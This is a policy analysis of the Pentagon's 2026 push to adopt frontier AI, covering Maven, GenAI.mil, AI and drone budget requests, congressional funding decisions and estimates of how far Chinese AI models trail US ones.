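On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave them and the Pentagon until October 3 to update their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. The aim was to close the "capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use.

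Under JCIDS, a capability gap was something the military could not do. Trump used the same phrase for the difference between civilian and military software. This second kind of gap opens whenever a company releases a better model, even if the military is performing every task well.

Trump referred to "adversaries" and "strategic competitors" but did not name any. He ordered the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, which could eventually supply the evidence for a proper threat test, but he did not tell anyone to wait for the results before buying AI.

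The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum-25, issued under President Biden. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. This describes the emphasis fairly, though Trump also called for rigorous testing and for technologies "optimized for their intended use." The public text uses the phrase "without delay" but sets no one-month deadline for agencies to deploy new models, though Kane and Chaudhry write that Trump required one. The 30-day rule is Hegseth's.

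### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven, its best-known AI program, in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted to use AI to search the footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir soon became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington, traces the program's history.

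The project led to the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can pick one, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, and order the strike. An Army corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024, and its targeting team of about 20 people matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Palantir later added language models, which help users search documents and develop plans.

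The United States began an air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports Pentagon figures showing that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, while unclassified use rose 38 percent. Peak daily use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes), rose 4,425 percent, to about 45 times its earlier level. Daily use reached about 20 billion tokens at one point.

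This use created more demand. Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was "really not the adversary at this point" but whether his office could keep up with its own users, who needed more and more computing power. DefenseScoop called computing power a major bottleneck that the Pentagon was preparing to address. The war also showed that planners needed a better view of their munitions stocks over the next 90 days. By September, Stanley's office was extending Maven to supply chains, force readiness and budgeting.

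On March 9, nine days into the campaign, Deputy Secretary Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, meaning an approved acquisition program with its own place in the budget. He argued that the Pentagon had to invest immediately to keep its "data-driven decision advantage." Like the Predator drone, Maven was in use before it became a regular program.

The figures are weaker evidence of a need for frontier AI than they look. A war would increase the use of almost any targeting software. The number of targets also measures how much the military did, not how many strikes were useful or mistaken. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Breaking Defense mentions reports that outdated intelligence was to blame.

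It is also hard to tell how much the language models contributed. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said image recognition had made targeting 10 times faster and language models had made it five times faster again. Anthropic's Claude had supplied all of Maven's language features, so there is no wartime comparison with a cheaper model.

### Threat, efficiency or race?

Hegseth's January strategy also created seven "Pace-Setting Projects." Each was to have one accountable leader, report progress monthly and hold a first demonstration within six months. Several involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The table sorts these projects and Maven by the main reason officials have publicly given for each.

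| Program | Purpose | Main public justification |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Find targets and plan strikes | Operational problem: more data than analysts can review |
| Swarm Forge | Develop ways to fight with and against AI-enabled systems, including drone swarms | Operational problem: too few cheap drones and no doctrine for using them in large numbers |
| Agent Network | Use AI agents to help plan campaigns and manage battles | General race |
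| Ender's Foundry | Speed up combat simulation | General race with "AI-enabled adversaries" |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | General race |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed ways of deterring enemies with "dynamic pressure" | General race |
| GenAI.mil | Give all personnel access to leading AI models | Efficiency |
| Enterprise Agents | Use AI agents for office work | Efficiency |

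The Pentagon doesn't name a particular enemy capability in any of these public justifications, so no program passes a strict threat test. Maven and Swarm Forge pass a looser test, which accepts an operational problem as justification. Open Arsenal might have a secret justification that passes the strict test, since technical intelligence is usually about particular foreign weapons.

The call for proposals in CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026) comes closest to a conventional requirement. It specifies at least four drones flying at once, equipment from more than one company, and the ability to work with poor communications. But its only reference to an enemy is the phrase "evolving threats." CDAO also invited companies to suggest new uses for swarms, which is closer to technology push.

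The race argument applies most broadly. In September, Stanley responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). He may be right, but the argument is little help in deciding what to buy, because it supports Agent Network and Ender's Foundry equally well.

### Does GenAI.mil save enough time?

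The claim that GenAI.mil improves efficiency is easier to check. The Pentagon launched the website in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* quotes a Pentagon official who said that one Army corps had used it to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, instead of the usual nine to 12 months. The official called such examples anecdotes. A proper comparison would also include the quality of the orders.

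Reported use has grown quickly:

- In June, officials claimed a 1,775 percent increase in AI use, but fewer than half of the staff had adopted it, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. A percentage that large mostly shows how low the starting point was.
- By July, GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users, as Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported.
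- In September, Graham reported more than two million users in one week. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, gave a much smaller figure for heavy users.

Office AI does not have to save much time to pay for itself. In an example with invented figures, access costs $20 a month per person and an hour of staff time is worth $50. Covering three million people would then cost $720 million a year, and the department would break even if each person saved about five hours a year.

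This calculation supports buying some AI, but not necessarily the newest model for everyone. The growth up to July is not evidence of demand for the newest models, because Grok and ChatGPT had not yet joined Gemini on the site. The benefits also vary. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that some early results in the military services had not lived up to the hype.

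### Has the Pentagon moved as fast as it promised?

Two additions to GenAI.mil took much longer than 30 days. On January 12, Hegseth said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join "later this month." OpenAI announced ChatGPT's addition on February 9 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added both on August 31. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had gone through months of security testing.

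These delays do not quite show that the 30-day rule failed. The 30 days start when a model is publicly released, and bringing a new company onto a secure network is harder than updating a model from a company already there. The dates when Google's new models reached GenAI.mil would be a better test, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published them.

In September, Stanley said that flexible contracts and online marketplaces had cut the time needed to choose a company from months to "single-digit days," but that the whole process, from inviting proposals to receiving authority to operate, "could be 18 months." An authority to operate is the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. Stanley called it one of the "clear bottlenecks." For commercial AI, then, security approval seems to cause more delay than the threat and cost tests do.

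Leaders can speed up some approvals. On May 1, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight. But Michael had said that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work, so the eight companies' models were not necessarily all ready to use.

The first demonstrations of the Pace-Setting Projects were due by July 9. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. That is probably too sweeping for two of the seven projects, GenAI.mil and Swarm Forge. GenAI.mil was in use before Hegseth signed the strategy. For Swarm Forge, a defense official told DefenseScoop (2026) in January that one operator in a Florida demonstration had used three types of armed drone to strike targets almost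 simultaneously. The report came out within a week of the strategy, so the strategy can hardly have produced this result. The AI office also picked 25 companies for a second Swarm Forge event on June 22–26, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*.

The claim is more plausible for the other five projects. But the lack of public results from them is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because Hegseth asked for demonstrations by military users and reports to senior officials, not public events. Without public results, outsiders cannot check whether the strategy has sped up anything except the spread of GenAI.mil.

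### The Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon's justifications became harder to check in September, when Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, and the new name did not mark any technical advance. Trump and his staff suggested that it would keep the government committed to accelerating the technology and countering adversaries, which repeats the argument that the United States is in an AI race.

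Stanley stayed in charge and said that existing programs would continue "uninterrupted." But in November the office's website listed only Stanley and his deputy, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). An anonymous source said that the Army colonel who had directed the Maven Smart System had left that job and that several other senior posts were empty. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running Maven.

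## Has Congress paid for the Pentagon's AI plans?

Congress has mostly not funded the Pentagon's AI plans. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $48.9 billion for AI and $53.6 billion for drones in its fiscal 2027 budget, all as one-time reconciliation money. By December 8, Congress had not passed a bill providing any of it. Lawmakers offered much smaller sums for drones in the base budget.

### Why money can stop what requirements do not

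Unlike the JROC, Congress has to divide a limited sum. Neither the Barrier Removal Board nor the Joint Acceleration Reserve lets the Pentagon bypass Congress's decisions.

Budgets are also slow. The Pentagon starts preparing one about two years before the fiscal year begins. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, so work on its budget started more than a year before Hegseth signed his AI strategy. Officials can add requests late, but they then have less time to work out what the money is for.

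Congress also usually passes the regular spending bills late. If they aren't finished by October, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level. The Pentagon cannot use stopgap money to start new programs or raise production rates unless Congress makes an exception. According to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, the department has begun 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 under a stopgap or a shutdown. In fiscal 2026, it did not receive full-year funding until February 3.

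Fiscal 2027 began the same way. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reported that Congress passed a stopgap on September 1 that lasts until December 11. The stopgap alone covers more than twice the 30 days that Hegseth allowed for deploying a new AI model.

These rules affect data centers much more than software subscriptions, because a new data center is almost certainly a new start. An office that paid for AI last year can usually keep paying for it, and if its license includes new models, switching to one probably doesn't count as a new start.

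### Competing with flight hours

Software that already has a budget can still lose its funding to other needs, because most military commands buy AI tools with operations and maintenance money, which also pays for training, fuel and repairs. The Pentagon has a separate appropriation for software, but it is a limited pilot.

Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the Iran war drained these accounts just as Trump was ordering faster adoption of AI. The head of the Navy said that his 2026 budget did not account for the war and that the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. Lackey wants Congress to set aside money specifically for AI software. He works for Onebrief, which sells AI-enabled planning software to military commands, and discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the funding.

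The squeeze is real. Senate appropriators later proposed $1.7 billion to cover an expected fuel shortfall in 2027 and $1.9 billion in flexible readiness money. But Lackey does not identify any AI purchase that a command canceled or delayed because of the war, and use of Maven and GenAI.mil grew quickly during the same months. The squeeze may have hurt headquarters-funded programs less than smaller vendors whose tools each command has to buy for itself, which would include Onebrief.

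In June, largely because of the war, the White House asked for an extra $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. About $17 billion of the Pentagon's share would go to operating costs and $21 billion to munitions. Lackey found no money specifically for AI software, although the request included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy." CSIS describes a larger group of items, worth almost $12 billion, that includes drones, satellite networks and advanced computing. Some of this could pay for AI, but the White House did not present AI software as an urgent wartime need.

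### What did the Pentagon ask for?

The administration wanted $1.5 trillion for national defense in fiscal 2027, including $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon. It asked for $350 billion of this through reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass spending without Democratic votes. White House budget officials also wanted to avoid matching increases in civilian spending.

Published figures for the AI part of the request vary widely. The best guide is section 7 of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which lists four items under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy."

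| Item in section 7 | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against them, logistics and training |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centers and other computing for AI |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Pace-Setting Projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
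| Total | $102.5 billion | |

DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* gives $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal initiative," less than the $46 billion often described as a government-owned "AI arsenal." The initiative would build secure data centers at several sites and fill them with AI chips and supercomputers.

The $29.5 billion initiative is probably part of the $46 billion, in which case adding the two figures would count the data centers twice. A Pentagon official described the initiative to DefenseScoop in almost the same words that the department used for the $46 billion, including the aim to "maximize federal buying power." The remaining $16.5 billion would cover other items on the Pentagon's list, such as computing run by contractors, regional centers near military commands and portable computers in shipping containers. This breakdown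 may not be exact, because DefenseScoop links the initiative to a new investment fund that the overview lists separately, at $1 billion.

Another published figure, $4.2 billion, could be part of the $46 billion or an addition to it, because the Pentagon did not itemize its infrastructure request in the overview. A third, $58.5 billion, covers military command networks as well as AI. The three AI lines in section 7 add up to $48.9 billion. If the $58.5 billion includes all three, the remaining $9.6 billion is for networks or for AI elsewhere in the budget.

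### The case for the AI arsenal

The Pentagon justified the $46 billion almost entirely on grounds of efficiency. Officials wrote that buying scattered clusters of AI chips as the need arose was "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable," and that shared infrastructure would avoid duplication and bring better prices. They also promised "enduring strategic advantage," but did not name an adversary or say how much computing power a rival had.

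An official asked about the plan told DefenseScoop that the White House's AI Action Plan had outlined the importance of AI infrastructure. This explains where the policy came from, but citing another government document does not establish a need.

The efficiency argument is a reasonable case for buying chips in bulk and sharing them, but it doesn't establish how much computing to buy. Buying in bulk often lowers the price of each chip, and a shared center should have fewer idle machines than many small ones. In section 7, officials gave no estimate of the savings, no forecast of demand and no comparison with renting from commercial providers, so a reader cannot apply even a rough version of the cost test.

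Stanley's fear that his office could not keep up with Maven's users is better evidence of a need for computing. The Pentagon could have forecast that need by estimating how many tokens its users would need in 2027 and the cost of processing them in its own data centers or in rented ones. It may have done this privately.

The threat-based justification is even weaker for the two smaller budget lines. Officials said the Pace-Setting Projects would help the department "stay ahead of our adversaries," which repeats the general race argument. They described AI-Enabled Deterrence only as a way to "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and kept the details classified.

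### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

The drone request has a more specific justification and a longer history. Under President Biden, the Pentagon started Replicator, an initiative to buy thousands of drones cheap enough to lose in battle, particularly for use in the Pacific. That focus suggests planners mainly had a war with China in mind.

The Trump administration folded Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The administration requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much, but only about $1 billion of that was in the base budget.

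The comparison exaggerates the growth because the $53.6 billion in reconciliation money was, in the Pentagon's words, a "multi-year investment." But the $1 billion in the base request alone was more than four times the 2026 budget.

Much of the money would not have gone to AI. The Pentagon planned to spend:

- $16.9 billion on drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and on encouraging companies to make more of them
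- $14.4 billion on defending more than 250 sites against drones
- $13.5 billion on logistics
- $4.5 billion on software and controls that let autonomous systems work together
- $4.3 billion on personnel, training and support

The software line is the closest to AI and makes up about 8 percent of the total. Even that software might not need a frontier model, since a small drone has to run it on a cheap onboard computer and may lose its connection to a data center.

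Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs DAWG, argued for the funding at a conference in September. Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* reports that he pointed to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and said an enemy could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship, leaving the United States "on the losing end of that cost imposition curve."

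This is a real threat argument, because it identifies a weapon and what it can do. But the interceptor's price should be compared with the expected damage from the drone, not with the drone's price. If each drone had a 1 percent chance of destroying the ship, an invented figure, the expected loss would be $20 million per drone. Firing a $1 million interceptor that reliably stops the drone would then be worthwhile, even though the interceptor costs 10 times as much as the drone.

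The price difference matters more in a long fight. An enemy that sends 1,000 such drones spends $100 million, while stopping them all with these interceptors costs $1 billion and may use up the stock. Marks's argument strongly supports cheaper defenses, which were about a quarter of the plan. It gives less direct support to buying attack drones, although the United States could try to impose similar costs on an enemy.

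Marks also said that special forces soldiers in Alabama were running an exercise with six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and that he wanted to standardize on one or two. More money might make this problem worse, because buying large numbers before choosing could leave the military with equipment it does not want, as happened with the surplus mine-resistant vehicles. Marks would not discuss the programs at stake because they are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were ready for so much money.

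He said he did not know whether DAWG would get the full request, and was most worried that it would get nothing and lose momentum.

### The reconciliation plan fails

The Pentagon's plan depended on Republicans passing a third reconciliation bill in two years. The first, in July 2025, gave defense about $157 billion. The second, in June 2026, provided $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security but nothing for defense.

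In June, *'A terrible risk': Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill* (Novelly, 2026) reported early opposition from the Republicans who run the Senate Appropriations Committee. Hegseth went to Congress the following week to lobby for the money. In July the House passed a budget plan that allowed $60 billion for defense through reconciliation, about a sixth of the request, and the Senate's version had the same figure. Republicans wanted to use the reconciliation bill for most of the items in the Iran war request, which was unlikely to get enough Democratic votes on its own. But the Senate put off its vote, and some Republicans feared the bill would hurt them in the midterm elections.

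Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, was willing to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending, according to Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*. In September the Pentagon's comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the department could ask appropriators to move some priorities into the base budget, which would mean cutting other investments or delaying them until 2028. Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026) reports that he mentioned autonomous warfare, space and munitions, but it does not quote him on AI data centers.

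In October, Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). On November 23, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. *Coons* (Beinart, 2026) adds that the final defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested.

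The elections have made this route unlikely to succeed. Republicans would have to pass a party-line bill before Democrats take control of the House on January 3.

### What was in the regular bills?

The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27 on June 24. The bill totaled about $1.07 trillion, in line with the base request. The committee gave DAWG $1 billion, the amount requested in the base budget, and gave a separate counter-drone task force $1.4 billion. It did not add the $17.1 billion in reconciliation money that the Pentagon wanted for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system.

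Senate appropriators released their draft on November 16, keeping almost the same total but rearranging the money within it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the administration moved core priorities out of the annual budget for the second year in a row. It argues that progress on munitions, drones and missile defense needs steady increases, and that none of it "will be achieved by one-time infusions of cash alone."

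They gave three main reasons. A company is more likely to build a new factory if it expects orders every year. A stopgap funding bill does not extend reconciliation money, so programs that depend on that money can run out of funds. And the Pentagon was spending the 2025 money slowly and had committed only half of it after almost a year.

The first reason is strong for missiles, which the military has to keep buying. It is somewhat weaker for data centers, because a building is a one-time expense. But AI chips go out of date, and electricity is a continuing expense. If, for example, half of the $46 billion bought chips that lasted five years, replacing them would cost about $4.6 billion a year. The Pentagon gave no such figure in section 7.

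The Pentagon has until fiscal 2029 to commit the 2025 money, so slow spending is not necessarily a sign of waste. But slow spending does weaken the claim that the department urgently needed another $350 billion, a point Democratic senators also raised.

Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into their base bill. They favored some programs much more than others, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

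| Program | Requested as reconciliation money | Senate draft, in the base budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 94% |
| Golden Dome | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

DAWG's share looks worse than it is because the draft covers one year and the request covered several. But the senators also included about $4.1 billion for 25 additional F-35 fighters, the opposite of the trade Michael had suggested.

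The AI infrastructure request probably went mostly unfunded too. The three programs in the table, plus $5.7 billion that the senators moved for the F-35, account for about $59 billion of the $69 billion. If these sums do not overlap, about $10 billion was left for everything else. Even if all of that went to AI infrastructure, it would cover less than a quarter of the request.

The draft is not law, and the committee wrote it as a starting point for debate and amendment.

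### The December deadline

As the stopgap neared its end, the White House asked Congress for exceptions in the next stopgap. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists Golden Dome and a new class of battleship among the requests, but not AI computing. Senate negotiators had already refused $1 billion for the battleship in the previous stopgap.

On December 3, Senate leaders were considering a package that would combine another stopgap spending bill with the annual defense policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would replenish munitions and might block money for offensive operations against Iran. According to *BGOV Budget* (Cohen, 2026), Trump repeated his call for $1.5 trillion that weekend, but officials at the same conference were discussing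 a smaller increase for munitions, a need Hurst put at $45 billion.

House appropriators released a new stopgap on December 8 that includes full-year funding for Congress, military construction and veterans, but leaves out the main defense bill. If it passes in that form, most of the Pentagon will remain on temporary funding, and money for the AI arsenal will probably have to wait for a full-year bill or a later budget.

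### What did lawmakers object to?

Few lawmakers seem to have disputed the threat. The Senate appropriators described China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as increasingly aligned adversaries, and criticized the Pentagon for buying innovative technology too slowly. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a policy bill that would create a new combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). A policy bill does not provide money, but the proposal suggests that its supporters saw a need for drones.

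Leading Republican appropriators objected mainly to the funding route. Democrats objected more to the total cost, the war with Iran and cuts to civilian programs. House Appropriations Committee Democrats also accused the Pentagon, in a fact sheet, of "grossly mismanaging" the money it already had. None of these objections was that the military needs less AI.

The plan also lacked public detail. CSIS notes that about 70 percent of the reconciliation request, including everything in section 7, would go to accounts run by the Defense Secretary's office, with little public explanation of how the office would use the money. That gives the office flexibility but makes oversight harder. Members of Congress can see classified details, so they may have known more about the drones. But the AI infrastructure request was mostly unclassified and still came with very little detail.

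The funding route is only part of the explanation. Once the Senate appropriators decided to move money into the base budget, they could have chosen AI or drones over munitions. They put munitions first, after a war that had depleted US stocks, and in doing so applied a kind of cost test. Missiles had known prices, willing manufacturers and an obvious shortage. The Pentagon had not shown anything comparable for $46 billion of computing.

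## What threat is named in the case for frontier AI, and how well is it known?

Officials who say the United States is in an AI race could be worried about any of three threats, which call for different purchases. A rival might use AI to fight better. A rival might develop much stronger AI before the United States does. Or advanced AI might itself be the danger, because people misuse it or lose control of it.

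| Threat | What it would justify buying | What is least certain |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's military use of AI | Defenses against particular weapons and cyberattacks; AI for the same contests | How well the rival uses the AI it has |
| A rival getting much stronger AI first | Computing, the best models, security for AI companies, intelligence on foreign AI | How close the rival is, and what a lead would be worth |
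| Misuse of AI or loss of control over it | Cyber and biological defenses, testing, research on control | How likely a disaster is, and whether more AI would make it likelier |

### What do officials say about China?

The Pentagon released its latest annual report on China's military on December 23, 2025 (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025). The report is the clearest official statement about a rival's military AI. In the main passages, quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), Pentagon officials wrote that China had invested during 2024 in AI for drones, surveillance, military decisions, cyber operations and information campaigns. They also wrote that Chinese language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading US models.

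Pentagon analysts wrote only that close ties between companies and the armed forces gave the Chinese military "an opportunity to incorporate" new AI technology, which does not mean it had a working system. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, China's leaders want "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI runs through the whole force, but the analysts thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for it.

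The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) adds that, according to the Pentagon, US limits on advanced chips had constrained China's AI industry, but smugglers had probably supplied some of these chips to the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei. Much of this evidence is from 2024, which is old for AI.

In its annual threat assessment in March, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said that China aimed to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030. The agencies did not say how far behind China was. They did give figures for missiles, predicting that the number able to strike the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. A planner can use those figures to decide how large a defense to build, but cannot get a value for *r*, the rival's capability, from "most capable competitor." The agencies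 offer policymakers more information in classified settings, which may include a value for *r*.

US intelligence agencies gave AI much more attention than in 2024 or 2025, but treated it mainly as something that affects every other threat, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That is a sensible way to describe a general-purpose technology, but it gives little help to a buyer who needs to know which enemy capability to counter. The Pentagon's list of Chinese uses of AI is more helpful, and it supports buying defenses against drones and cyberattacks more directly than it supports giving every employee a frontier model.

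### How far behind are Chinese models?

Public testers do give numbers, mostly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models:

- Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to 14.
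- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.
- Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, whose editors concluded that the gap had "effectively closed." The best US model led by 2.7 percent in March.
- British government testers put open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the leaders, according to The Decoder. At the start of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

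On July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

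Moonshot's own results were less one-sided. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks in the company's published results. K3 beat OpenAI's best model on 19 of them but Anthropic's on only 12. The Decoder reported that K3 also trailed US models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of a US crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a better one).

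Most of these estimates are compatible with China being several months behind on average and about level on some tasks, which is a wide range for setting a requirement.

### Why is the gap so hard to measure?

Some of the disagreement is about units. On the scale CAISI uses for cyber skills, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by

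*10^(d/400)*

Suppose a US model leads a Chinese one by 100 points. On tasks that the US model solves 50 percent of the time, the Chinese model succeeds 36 percent of the time. On easier tasks, which the US model solves 95 percent of the time, the Chinese model succeeds 91 percent of the time. The same 100-point lead produces a gap of 14 percentage points on the harder tasks and four on the easier ones. A small percentage gap may therefore mean only that the test was easy.

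Months are a better unit for planners, but the difference in capability that a month represents depends on the speed of progress. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the leading companies began improving twice as fast, a four-month gap would equal about 16 points.

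The figures are also weakest for cyber operations, where the military most needs them. CAISI had to base its preliminary estimate of K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for the other models.

Secrecy is harder to fix. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered publicly released models, but a company may have a better model it hasn't released, and a military may have a version trained on classified data.

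A rival can also use American models. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defense. To that extent, a better US model improves the rival's AI too. Buying that model sooner would not prevent this, but better security at AI companies might. In Memorandum 11, his June order on AI in national security, Trump told agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks."

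Finally, a military can own a good model and use it badly, or take so long to approve it that the advantage is gone. A rough measure of the US military's lead, in months, is

*lead = g + d(R) − d(U)*

where *g* is how far the rival's companies trail US ones, and *d(R)* and *d(U)* are the times that the rival's military and the US military take to put a new model to use. Epoch AI's average for *g* is seven months. If *d(U)* is the 18 months that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said its full process could take, the US military would be ahead only if China's military took more than 11 months. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, it would be six months ahead even if China's military adopted new models immediately.

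This exaggerates the problem for companies that already have approval, but it suggests that the Chinese threat is a better argument for faster security approvals than for more expensive models. The Cipher Brief published a similar argument that the fastest military, not the one with the best model, will win the AI race.

Nobody has published a good estimate of *d(R)*. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) tries to judge whether China's military is ready for battle, partly through interviews with officers from the United States, Taiwan, India and other places who had encountered it at sea, in the air and on land. Such interviews are a good way to learn how a crew handles a ship, but they probably reveal much less about the software in a command center.

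Better intelligence could clarify the threat. In Memorandum 11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI, including how other countries use it, which benchmarks cannot show. Trump also wanted the State Department to share the findings with allies. He set deadlines for the procurement changes he ordered, but not for this work.

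### Could a rival build much stronger AI first?

China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but this does not mean that it is about to build something far beyond today's models. The most serious official treatment of that possibility is in the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

The text of the provision is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The committee has to assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It also has to:

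- forecast the development of AI models and the technologies behind them
- write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist
- study how such systems would affect military commanders
- estimate the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon needs
- analyze how adversaries could use advanced AI, and develop ways to defend against it

Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced an earlier version in the U.S. Senate (2025), wanted to call it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Congress chose a vaguer name but kept AGI among the committee's duties.

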